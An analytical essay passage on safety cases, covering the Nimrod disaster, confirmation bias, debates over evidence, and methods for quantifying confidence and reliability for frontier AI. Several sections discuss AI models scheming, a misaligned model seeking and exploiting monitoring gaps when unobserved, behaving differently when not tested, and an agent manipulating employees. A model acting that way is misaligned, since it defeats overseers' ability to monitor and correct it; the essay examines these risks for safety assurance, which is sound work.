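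Now suppose the developer ran all five tests and reported only two that the system passed. An unsafe system passes at least two of the five 91% of the time, so the developer could usually have written the same report about an unsafe system. The true chance that the system is unsafe is 9.2%, almost the same as before any testing. Both reported results are accurate and the tests are as sensitive as before, but the reviewer also needs to see the other three results.

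Examining unwelcome results harder than welcome ones is a more common mistake than deliberately hiding a failed test. For example, an engineer might look for and find a fault in a test that failed, but never look for the same fault in the tests that passed. Something like this may have happened in Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6, when five employees whose answers were awkward for the company's argument changed them after the company followed up.

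### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe after the aircraft refuelled in mid-air. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The defence ministry had paid the Nimrod's manufacturer to write a safety case, which took four years and was complete by 2005. According to passages quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books, it cost more than £400,000, and the people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the fleet was getting older and harder to maintain, and the air force had begun to use it much more heavily, in Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan.

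Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, describes what the manufacturer missed. Since the 1960s, poor design and later modifications had left fuel close to pipes at 400 degrees in the bottom of the fuselage. There had been leaks in the 1970s and 1980s. The bay where the fire started had no automatic fire suppression, and the crew could not reach it. Nobody needed a more sensitive test to see that the fuel was close to a heat source. The manufacturer had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including this one, but the safety case was signed off during a PowerPoint presentation. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft took no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

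One of the twelve shortcomings that Haddon-Cave lists for military safety cases in general closely fits Leveson's argument. He says they tended to be self-fulfilling prophecies, in which people argued that an aircraft was safe instead of asking how its hazards might make it unsafe. Most of the other shortcomings have different causes and could arise without any bias. Consultants wrote enormous documents about aircraft they might never have seen, gave trivial hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones, and described the aircraft as designed, not as it had become with age.

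Haddon-Cave traced the loss to seven factors over three decades, including the outsourced safety case, which he thought had been the best opportunity to catch the danger. Leveson therefore overstates the finding when she writes, in the same slides, that the investigation held the use of safety cases primarily responsible for the accident. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), a defence of the practice, relies on Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss. In 2017 he still called safety cases "invaluable", although he also said that the military's safety cases had become positively dangerous because they lulled people into a false sense of security.

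Haddon-Cave therefore blamed the execution and the military's habits, not the idea of a safety case. That only partly answers Leveson, because people seem to make the same mistakes with safety cases in different industries, and if so, defenders can't dismiss each one as an isolated failure of execution. Haddon-Cave points out that the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard about bureaucratic safety cases, written by outsiders to satisfy the rules, and about auditors who followed the paperwork without asking whether the safety case was adequate.

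### Why the ministry kept the name

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that people would focus on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, in full or in principle. The new name was among the four it rejected, according to *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) by the new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA). He had also recommended a single, concise risk case for each type of aircraft, kept up to date throughout its life. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* counts this as completed, through regulations on "air system safety cases". But he had wanted the MAA to own these documents, and it only audits them.

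The rejected name, "risk case", would probably have made less difference than the other changes. Haddon-Cave defined a risk case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (reduced as far as is reasonably practicable). Someone writing one would still have had to confirm something, and so would have been just as tempted to look for confirming evidence. The lessons of the accident still spread beyond the military. For instance, ONR's guidance for nuclear inspectors includes an appendix on the Nimrod shortcomings.

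### Evidence on whether the practice works

Leveson has complained that supporters of safety cases offer strong advocacy instead of scientific evidence. Some supporters largely agree that evidence is lacking. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), who work on safety cases at the University of York, report little empirical evidence of the benefits of safety cases and accept that confirmation bias is a credible criticism. They add that the same questions about effectiveness and cost apply to every safety activity and remain unanswered for most of them. Sujan and colleagues (2016) cite studies that found little evidence for safety cases as a tool for regulators.

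Comparisons between industries don't settle the question. In her 2011 paper, Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that she gave no source and that published North Sea data did not support her claim. He used to regulate offshore oil and gas for HSE, so he knows the data well, but he also helped develop the safety case regime he is defending.

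Leveson (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, observes that civil aviation has one of the best safety records and relies on prescriptive rules. She also cites the US Navy's submarine safety programme. Wilkinson considers submarines a poor comparison, because one organisation runs a few similar classes of them, while many companies run offshore platforms that are nearly all different. In the same exchange, Leveson warns against crediting safety cases with Britain's low rate of workplace accidents, since Britain did well for a century before it had them. The warning is sound, but it also applies to her point about aviation, which differs from other industries in many ways besides how it is regulated.

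Even within one industry, comparing accidents before and after the introduction of safety cases could easily mislead. Suppose that 100 oil platforms each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a major accident every year, and that safety cases, if they work, halve that chance. Over 20 years, the industry should expect two major accidents without safety cases and one with safety cases that work. But because accidents happen at random, there is still a 26% chance of two or more if safety cases work, and a 41% chance of one or none if they do nothing.

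The most useful study in this dispute is a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra of the literature on British safety case rules. As Wilkinson quotes it, Vectra found good support for the view that the rules improved how companies identified and controlled hazards, because companies had to examine their operations systematically, which some had never done before. Vectra found mixed views on safety culture, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. This is evidence against the idea that writing a safety case mainly makes people overlook danger. However, Vectra reviewed perceived benefits, and a company might have found the same hazards if the law had required only the systematic examination and not the argument that followed.

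There is even less evidence on reviewers' judgement. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that producing a safety case without confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. That claim is about the people who write safety cases, and a good reviewer might still correct for their bias. Leveson thinks reviewers have the same bias. A contributor to the mailing list disagrees in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, having seen no difference between how assessors work with safety cases and how they work in civil aerospace, where some companies submit the same documents. This is one engineer's impression, and assessors could be equally biased in both settings.

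An experiment could test this more directly. Researchers could plant flaws in a system's design and give one group of reviewers the safety case, another group the same evidence without the argument, and a third the safety case plus an argument that the system is unsafe. The number of flaws each group found would be much more informative than another comparison of accident rates.

### A standard that developers may not meet

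Leveson worries that people will fail to see a danger, while Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research worries that AI developers may know they cannot rule one out and go ahead anyway. In January 2025, he considered "high-assurance safety cases", in which a company would thoroughly argue that its AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. As an illustration, he set the limit at 0.25% over the company's whole lifetime. This is his guess at a risk low enough that it might justify proceeding without further delay, though he has some sympathy for 1%.

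Greenblatt gave companies less than a 20% chance of making such a safety case if they built AI within four years that outperforms top human experts. He had two main reasons.

The first is security. Someone who stole the model could run it without the company's safeguards, so the company would have to protect it against the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable states. Greenblatt doubts that any company could do this in four years, especially without severely reducing its productivity.

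The second is scheming. If all the evidence about a model looked quite favourable, which he considered about 15% likely, he might still put the probability of scheming at around 3%. Lowering that to 0.25% requires evidence that is about 12 times as likely to appear if the situation is safe as if it is dangerous. A method with no false alarms would have to detect about 92% of dangerous cases. Monitoring and restrictions might achieve this, but he saw perhaps a 40% chance that the company could not make even a tenfold improvement and stay competitive.

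Greenblatt's numbers are personal judgements, and other experts would choose different ones, but his reasoning depends less on the exact figures. A model can be safe without anyone being able to show that it is. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that a model isn't scheming still can't tell whether it is, and a high-assurance safety case would have to show that it isn't. Earlier AI systems could speed up the research. On fairly optimistic assumptions, Greenblatt estimated that they would add the equivalent of six years of work, but five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need their own safety cases.

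Greenblatt also doubted that a company would stop if it failed to make a safety case. A pause long enough to solve these problems could take many years and end the company's position as a leading developer. He often wouldn't want a comparatively responsible company to pause alone, because it could use its models to reduce the risk from less careful companies. He is therefore less enthusiastic about tests that could support a safety case if they went well but would change nobody's plans if they went badly. He would prefer researchers to look for evidence of danger that outsiders can understand, or to find out which safety techniques work best.

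One reply is that a failed attempt to write a safety case would give outsiders evidence they can understand. That is true if the company has to publish the attempt, or if a government can stop the company from going ahead. Greenblatt considered government action on that scale unlikely in the time available. If he is right, a safety case could still help a company decide where to focus its effort, but it would not prevent a dangerous release.

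### Are aircraft and reactors the wrong comparison?

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, objects that the analogy with safety engineering is misleading. An aircraft is hard to make safe because it has so many parts, but engineers understand the parts and can test them. An AI system may have only a few components, but one of them is a model that nobody understands. More importantly, the dangers that AI companies want to control with safety cases involve an adversary, either a malicious user or the model itself. People have tried to write similar cases for security, but Shlegeris considers that work experimental, so AI developers cannot rely on the reputation that safety cases have in other industries.

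An adversary also makes confirmation bias more dangerous. Nobody was hiding the danger in the Nimrod, and it was there for years before a leak in the wrong place led to an accident. If the developer of an AI model overlooks a gap in its monitoring, a misaligned model may look for that gap and use it when nobody is watching. The developer therefore can't assume that an overlooked danger will lead to harm as rarely as it would by accident.

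Other researchers have replied that a developer might be able to show that a model is not an adversary, and Shlegeris accepted that he should not have ignored this possibility. Nobody knows how to show this for very capable models, but finding out is one of the main aims of alignment research. On this view, we should keep asking for safety cases and delay dangerous models if good ones are hard to write. That seems to be the right demand for the public to make. Shlegeris's objection still applies to a developer who treats a well-organised document as proof of the kind of safety that airlines have.

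### Making someone argue the other side

Defenders of safety cases reply to Leveson that a written argument gives other people something to challenge. She says that most of the published safety cases she has seen are incorrect, but she could find the mistakes because the writers had set out their reasoning. An engineer who approves a system on instinct may be just as biased and leaves much less to criticise.

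Developers can also build criticism into the safety case itself. Bloomfield and Rushby want its writers to search systematically for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument, and record them as engineers do with hazards. The writers must then either show that each doubt is unfounded or change the system or the argument. This makes it harder to forget an awkward fact. But if the writers also choose the doubts and decide when they have answered them, any bias in how they wrote the case can also affect how they criticize it.

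A stronger remedy is to commission a separate team to argue that the system is unsafe or that the safety case fails. This is close to what Leveson recommends, and DeepMind's outside reviewers did something similar with their three counter-cases. The opposing team will have its own bias, which may be why those reviewers used accidents against an argument about sabotage. Someone else therefore has to judge between the two sides. If the opposing team finds nothing, that doesn't prove the system is safe, any more than other clean results do.

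Regulators are the obvious candidates for this role. Wilkinson agrees that confirmation bias matters, and says it is why Britain and Australia put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge by the offshore regulator. He also points out that prescriptive rules have the same problem, because they rest on an unstated promise that whoever follows them will be safe.

Leveson thinks that such a regulator would need more resources than is practical in many countries, including the United States. By her figures, Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as oil rigs, and Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations. The regulator must also have the expertise to judge any kind of argument that a company chooses to make. One European official relied on companies' probability calculations even though his staff could not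 understand the designs. When Leveson asked him how he could tell whether the calculations were right, he had no answer.

### Does anyone understand the argument?

The official's problem could become common in AI. Writing a good safety case used to require a good understanding of the system, so the document was evidence that somebody had it. Barrett and colleagues argue that we can no longer assume this, because AI can now write coherent documents that nobody understands and companies are under pressure to decide quickly. In August 2026, they proposed assessing the decision-maker's understanding separately from the safety case.

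Their method produces two documents. Experts write the first, an "Understanding Basis", which extends the safety case by explaining how the argument connects to evidence, how it compares with outside knowledge, and which simplifications it relies on. An argument might treat an AI agent as an employee, for example, which is false but may be close enough to the truth to be useful. To counter the effects of confirmation bias, the experts also look for "pathological coherence", where an argument is coherent only because somebody has left out awkward facts or drawn the boundary of the system too narrowly.

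The person who has to decide writes the second document, a "Personal Understanding Statement". It covers four subjects:

- the argument for safety;
- the system and its setting;
- the decision and what follows if it is wrong;
- the reasons for facing this decision and not some alternative.

For each subject, the decision-maker has to show that they can reason about it, explain it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it. Proposed exercises include defending the safety case without help from AI and dealing with a plausible AI-written analysis that contains a logical flaw. Decision-makers may rely on other people's understanding, but they must say where they do so and why they trust those people. They also list what they do not understand and state whether the decision depends on it.

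Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two examples. In the first, a team of four spent 12 weeks playing the experts and the decision-maker at the imaginary robotics company. They began with a plan to let the whole company use Gemini 2.5, but found objections they could not answer. They narrowed the plan to a coding agent for the product team, then changed the decision itself. The company would pay for better controls and more evidence, and decide later whether to deploy the agent.

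The team also compared their safety case with British government work on the risk from human insiders. They noticed that they had not considered whether the agent might manipulate employees, or help a malicious one reach systems and data. This is a small but encouraging example of how comparison with another field can reveal dangers that a safety case missed.

For their second example, Barrett and colleagues chose the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) because the stakes and the uncertainty are both extreme. They only sketched how their method would apply to it. They could identify some parts of the argument that were less well justified, but an argument about a general kind of future AI has to rely more on theory and indirect evidence than one about a particular product.

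Neither trial tested whether the method can measure understanding. Barrett and colleagues devised the tests for decision-makers but never gave them to anyone, so nobody knows whether they are practical or whether people who pass make better decisions. The imaginary company had no real controls to examine, which limited how far the team could check the argument against evidence. The team also did not analyse the residual risk. No comparison team spent the same 12 weeks improving an ordinary safety case, so the useful changes to the robotics plan may have come from the extra time and attention.

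The team found that preparing the statements forced them to admit gaps in their own understanding, even though they had worked on the safety case. A chief executive would usually be much further from the details, and might rely on a chief technology officer, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how the executive could show that trust in the whole chain is justified.

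## Can confidence in a whole safety case be given a number?

An executive who has to trust a long chain of experts may ask them how sure they are. The experts could answer with the probability that the system causes harm, or with their confidence that the argument about that harm is sound. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett et al.) explains the difference with a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts a sunny day, and such forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20, we can be 95% confident in the prediction. The 95% describes how reliable such forecasts are and is separate from the prediction itself.

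A developer might say, "We are 95% confident that the yearly risk is below one in a million." The executive needs both figures, because a developer can usually raise the confidence by weakening the claim, for example to a yearly risk below one in 1,000.

### Seven parts of a small argument

Barrett's team used made-up confidence figures to calculate confidence in a small piece of the cyber safety case described earlier. The claim is that the developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Monitoring has to detect the attack within one day, staff have to revise the safety case within five, and they then have one day to take the model offline. Each of these three steps rests on evidence and on a side-claim that the evidence is relevant, such as that a trial of the emergency procedure resembled real conditions. That makes six parts, and the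 seventh is a side-claim that there is no delay between the steps.

| Step | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revise the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Take the model offline within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| No delay between the steps | | 80% | 80% |

The product method multiplies all seven figures, which gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.80, or about 17%. The sum-of-doubts method instead adds up the doubt in each part, which is 100% minus the confidence in it, and subtracts the total from 100%. Here the doubts total 150%, so the result is negative and the method does not guarantee any confidence.

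The team then worked backwards from an overall confidence of 95%. If every part has the same confidence *p*, the two methods require

1 − 7(1 − *p*) = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 99.29% (sum of doubts);

*p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 99.27% (product).

Either way, each part needs about 99.3% confidence. That would be very hard to justify for a forecast about people, such as whether managers would switch off a profitable product. A whole safety case is also much larger than this fragment. Multiplying 70 parts at 99.3% each gives about 60%, and each part would need about 99.93% to bring the total back to 95%.

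The product method assumes that the parts are independent, meaning that whether one is true doesn't change the probability that the others are. That is doubtful here, since the same budget and staff may support all three steps. The sum of doubts doesn't require independence. The argument fails if at least one part is false, and the probability of that can't exceed the sum of each part's probability of being false. If two parts are sometimes false together, the sum counts those occasions twice, which makes the result more cautious.

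For example, suppose that two claims each have a 10% chance of being false. The chance that both are true is 90% if they always fail together, 81% if they are independent and 80% if they never fail together. The sum of doubts gives the worst case, 80%. Barrett's team mistakenly lists independence as an assumption of both methods. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, confirm that the sum of doubts needs no assumption about dependence. They also point out that multiplying the figures for the three steps is exactly right if each figure is the confidence that the step succeeds *given that the earlier ones did*.

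Under both methods, a safety case can score higher after losing an essential step. If the developer deletes the step about taking the model offline, the product rises from 17% to 31%. A more thorough safety case can also score lower because it has more parts to doubt. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) reply that the shortened argument would no longer support its conclusion, so someone would have to repair it before calculating anything. They warned that the absolute values "carry little significance", and in August 2025 they stopped recommending either method for general use.

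A low score doesn't mean the system is probably dangerous, either. The 17% is the chance that all seven parts hold, and if one part failed, staff might still take the model offline in time.

### Fifty copies of one forecaster

Barrett's team tried using a language model instead of human experts to supply the starting figures. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then estimate again.

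Their panel consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The team gave each copy one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst, and set the model to produce varied answers. In every round, each copy estimated the probability of an event. The process ended when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average weighted towards copies whose estimates had changed least between rounds.

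To validate the panel, the team gave it 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions were newer than the model's training data, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The panel was better calibrated on these questions than Metaculus's human forecasters. Good calibration means that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time.

This is promising, but a forecaster can be well calibrated and still not very informative. Someone who knows that 40% of such questions end in "yes" could answer "40%" every time and be perfectly calibrated, without any idea which events will happen. The panel did tend to give less extreme probabilities than the humans.

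The team then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyber safety case was to turn out to be justified. The panel put seven of them between 62% and 73%, including 66% for the concern that testers under pressure might choose biased tasks. It gave 19% to the eighth, the concern that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning. Over ten runs, the standard deviation for each defeater was only four to seven percentage points, which the team considers an advantage of the method.

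Answers can be repeatable and still wrong, like the readings of the bathroom scales in the earlier example. All 50 copies learned from the same data, so they are likely to share the same gaps, and telling one that it is an economist does not give it an economist's experience. The weighting also gives more weight to a copy that sticks to its first answer, whether or not that answer was right. A newer model would probably forecast better, but its answers would still be hard to check, because a defeater such as "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring" has no deadline and no agreed test of whether it came true. The Metaculus questions had both, so success on them is only weak evidence that the panel can judge defeaters.

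### When the argument itself is wrong

Even a small doubt about an argument matters a great deal when the risk it claims is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is right only if the report's argument is sound. The overall probability is

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed),

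where the vertical bar means "given that the argument is". Suppose that there is a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 1% if the argument were flawed. Then

P(harm) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001.

This is one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the risk in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues use a lower chance of a flawed argument, one in 1,000, and get a risk of just over one in a million.

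The table keeps the one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw and the 1% risk if there is one, and changes only the claimed risk.

| Claimed risk | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 990 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Zero | 1 in 100,000 |

A developer can ignore the possibility of a flaw in the argument when claiming a risk of one in ten, but not when claiming that harm is impossible. Ord and colleagues argue that the extra uncertainty is more likely to raise a very low estimate than to lower it, because when the claimed risk is one in a billion, almost any other value would be higher.

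They consider a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw rather optimistic. A statistical study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Journals also don't retract every flawed paper. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on the arithmetic.

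These comparisons are loose, because arithmetic is seldom the main worry in a safety case. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the background theory, in the model that applies it to a particular case, and in the calculation. DeepMind's reviewers found problems of the first two kinds. They doubted the theory that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, and they could not find a description of the whole system. One in 1,000 therefore seems much too low for frontier AI.

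The risk if the argument is flawed may be even harder to estimate. It is the risk we would assume if we could not rely on the argument at all, and people disagree about how large that risk is for a powerful new model.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the same formula for combining confidence in a safety case with the risk it claims. If a developer has 95% confidence in the whole argument, and the risk would be 1% if the argument failed, the overall risk is at least 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000, however small the claimed risk. To meet the target of one in ten million from Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the risk if the argument failed would have to be below about two in a million. At 95% confidence, the argument can therefore provide only a small part of the justification for such a low figure.

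### Putting the calculations to the test

Researchers have proposed more sophisticated ways to combine confidence. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of them for NASA. Five used Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which distinguish disbelief in a claim from lack of evidence, and one used weighted averages. Most of the proposers' only evidence that their technique worked was an example that gave a plausible answer.

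Graydon and Holloway reproduced ten of the techniques' examples, then looked for variations that gave implausible results. They found some for nine of the twelve techniques.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe some of these counterexamples. In one, a safety argument depends on a complete list of hazards. When confidence in the list fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%, so an engineer who had almost certainly missed some hazards could still report a reassuring figure. In another, two claims with 95% and 50% confidence have an average of 72.5%. Dividing the stronger claim into ten smaller ones, each with 95% confidence, raises the average to 90.9%, although the evidence is the same.

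A few bad results do not prove that a technique usually fails. But Graydon and Holloway argue that its supporters should validate it with controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone uses it to justify deploying a critical system. This seems reasonable, since a precise but wrong percentage could be more persuasive than "we don't know". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

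### Removing doubts before calculating

Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the techniques failed because they tried to decide whether an argument is sound and measure its strength at the same time. Assurance 2.0 separates these tasks and allows people to calculate a probability only after the first is complete. The first task starts with a search for defeaters, and the developer has to resolve every credible one. The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, which means that reviewers have considered the doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision.

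In the cyber example, Barrett's team includes the defeater that some new kinds of attack have gone undetected for many weeks. Until the developer deals with it, the claim that monitoring will detect every new attack within a day has no support, and neither does any claim that depends on it. Under Assurance 2.0, nobody would have calculated the 17% before the developer had dealt with this defeater.

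A safety case can leave some doubts unresolved if their combined risk is negligible. For instance, reviewers might accept ten minor warnings from a program that checks code for errors, but not 100. This test is harder to apply to frontier AI. To show that a doubt about novel attacks is negligible, the developer would have to estimate the likelihood and severity of attacks nobody has seen. Bloomfield and Rushby also say that justified confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works. They wrote this mainly about traditional computer systems, and nobody understands a large language model that well.

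The rule answers Graydon and Holloway's most extreme counterexample, because a reviewer with 0.01% confidence in the list of hazards would reject the argument before doing any calculation. It helps less at intermediate levels of confidence. A reviewer who is 85% sure that the list is complete still has to decide whether to call the argument sound, and Assurance 2.0 sets no general threshold for that decision. The reviewer could also be wrong that no credible doubt remains, so Ord and colleagues' formula still applies.

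Numbers seem most useful for comparing improvements to the same safety case. Barrett's team supposes that refuting the defeater about undetected attacks would raise confidence in the monitoring evidence from 60% to 85%, and confidence in the whole case from 17% to 25%. Refuting the defeater that staff might ignore the shutdown procedure would raise confidence in the whole case only to 20%. If both took the same effort, the developer should start with the monitoring. The inputs are made up, but the developer can vary them to see whether the order changes. Judging the inputs can also be worthwhile. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that two reviewers who formally weighed the company's evidence found the process valuable, although the outputs were "not directly useful".

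### When a second argument helps

Bloomfield and Rushby now choose a calculation based on how the claims support the conclusion. The table shows how much this choice changes the result for three claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

| How the claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| It needs all three, and they may depend on each other in any way. | Sum of doubts | At least 55% |
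| It needs all three, and they are independent. | Product | 61% |
| Each covers a separate and equally important set of circumstances. | Average | 85% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, but they share the same weaknesses. | Highest of the three | 90% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, and their weaknesses are independent. | Product of doubts | 99.7% |

The average makes sense if the system will meet only one of the sets of circumstances. If it will meet them all and has to be safe in each, the conclusion depends on all three claims, and the average is too high.

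The bottom two rows are for separate lines of argument. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives them 95% confidence in this, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives them 90%. If the two methods have independent weaknesses, both arguments fail 5% × 10% = 0.5% of the time, so confidence rises to 99.5%. If static analysis removes only doubts that testing has already removed, confidence stays at 95%.

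With weaker arguments, the uncertainty is much greater. Two arguments that each give 49% confidence could together give anything from 49%, if they settle the same doubts, to 98%, if they settle entirely different ones. Assuming independence gives 74%.

Dependence therefore has opposite effects in the two kinds of argument. When a conclusion needs every claim, it is better for the claims to fail together, because at least one is then false less often. When each argument supports the conclusion by itself, it is better for them to fail separately, because one can still hold when the other fails. A developer who assumes independence may be too cautious in the first situation and much too confident in the second.

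Bloomfield and Rushby deal with uncertainty about independence by multiplying again. If engineers are 90% confident that testing and static analysis are different enough, the result is 99.5% × 90%, or about 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, which is implausible, because the engineers don't lose the test results by adding static analysis. If the two methods turn out to have the same weaknesses, Bloomfield and Rushby's own rule for that situation still gives 95%. A better estimate would be

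0.90 × 99.5% + 0.10 × 95% ≈ 99%.

Bloomfield and Rushby say their method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, but this result suggests the method needs the same kind of testing as the earlier techniques.

Bloomfield and Rushby also show that a second piece of evidence is most useful when it would be surprising given only the first piece, but unsurprising if the claim is true. Suppose that after a model passes one test, a developer is 75% confident that it is safe, and that a safe model would certainly pass a second test. If the tests are so similar that a model that passed the first has a 98% chance of passing the second, passing both raises confidence only to 0.75 ÷ 0.98, or 77%. If the tests are different enough that the chance is 80%, passing both raises confidence to 94%.

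A second argument can also greatly reduce the risk from a hidden flaw. In the one-in-a-billion example, suppose the developer has two arguments, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk rises to 1% only if both are flawed. If the flaws are independent, the overall risk falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 90 million. But if a flaw in the first argument has a one-in-ten chance of also affecting the second, the overall risk falls only to about one in a million. For an AI model, a shared flaw could be the false assumption that it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

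## How much safety can tests and operating records establish?

Most of the figures in those calculations were judgements. Statistical assurance instead starts by counting how many times people tested or used the system and how many times it failed. Analysts don't have to explain why the system works or imagine how it might fail.

### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose that a system has the same probability *p* of failing in every trial, and that the trials are independent. It will get through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

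(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 30,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is one in 10,000. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all the trials without a failure. The probability that the system meets the limit isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely the system was to meet the limit before testing.

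A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need about 47,000 trials to make the same claim. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% would instead take about 46,000 clean trials. The number of trials rises in direct proportion to the strictness of the claim, so a limit ten times lower needs ten times as many. To support a limit of one failure per billion hours, a system would have to run for three billion clean hours. Running day and night, one copy would take about 340,000 years, and 10,000 copies would take about 34 years.

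By the same formula, after *n* clean trials we still can't rule out about three failures in the next *n*. If an AI model answered a billion requests today without a failure, it could still fail three times on another billion tomorrow.

### Why testing cannot prove very high reliability

Aviation authorities commonly require catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to happen less than once in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement isn't excessive. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

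In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software to this standard. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of about 114 years to produce the first failure, and few developers of such expensive systems could afford more than ten copies.

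Testers can also repair each fault they find and project the improvement forward, but reaching the required reliability this way can still take far too long. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment on six programs and projected that the first program would need 23 repairs, with the 23rd fault alone taking about 340,000 years to find. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that often cause failures tend to show up early, so later faults take longer to find and removing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

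Separate teams can also write several versions of a program, so that the working versions can outvote one that fails. This helps, but much less than it would if the versions failed independently, because an input that is hard for one team tends to be hard for the others.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a tester should expect after a clean run. If the tester has no earlier knowledge of the system and has seen *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further *t* clean hours is

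*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only about a 0.1% chance of running another million. They concluded that even if engineers wrote software this reliable, nobody would know until people had used it for a very long time. One solution is to design the surrounding plant or vehicle so that no single program has to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not let designers assume that critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, a rate that about 30,000 failure-free trials can support.

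Faster computers have since made simulated tests much quicker to run. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, says this mostly moves the doubt to the simulator and the software that decides whether each answer is right. The two also object to readers who credited them with a fixed limit for all software, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Butler and Finelli had already described a theoretical exception. If a system receives only one input a month and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing would be enough for the one-in-a-billion standard.

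### What earlier evidence can contribute

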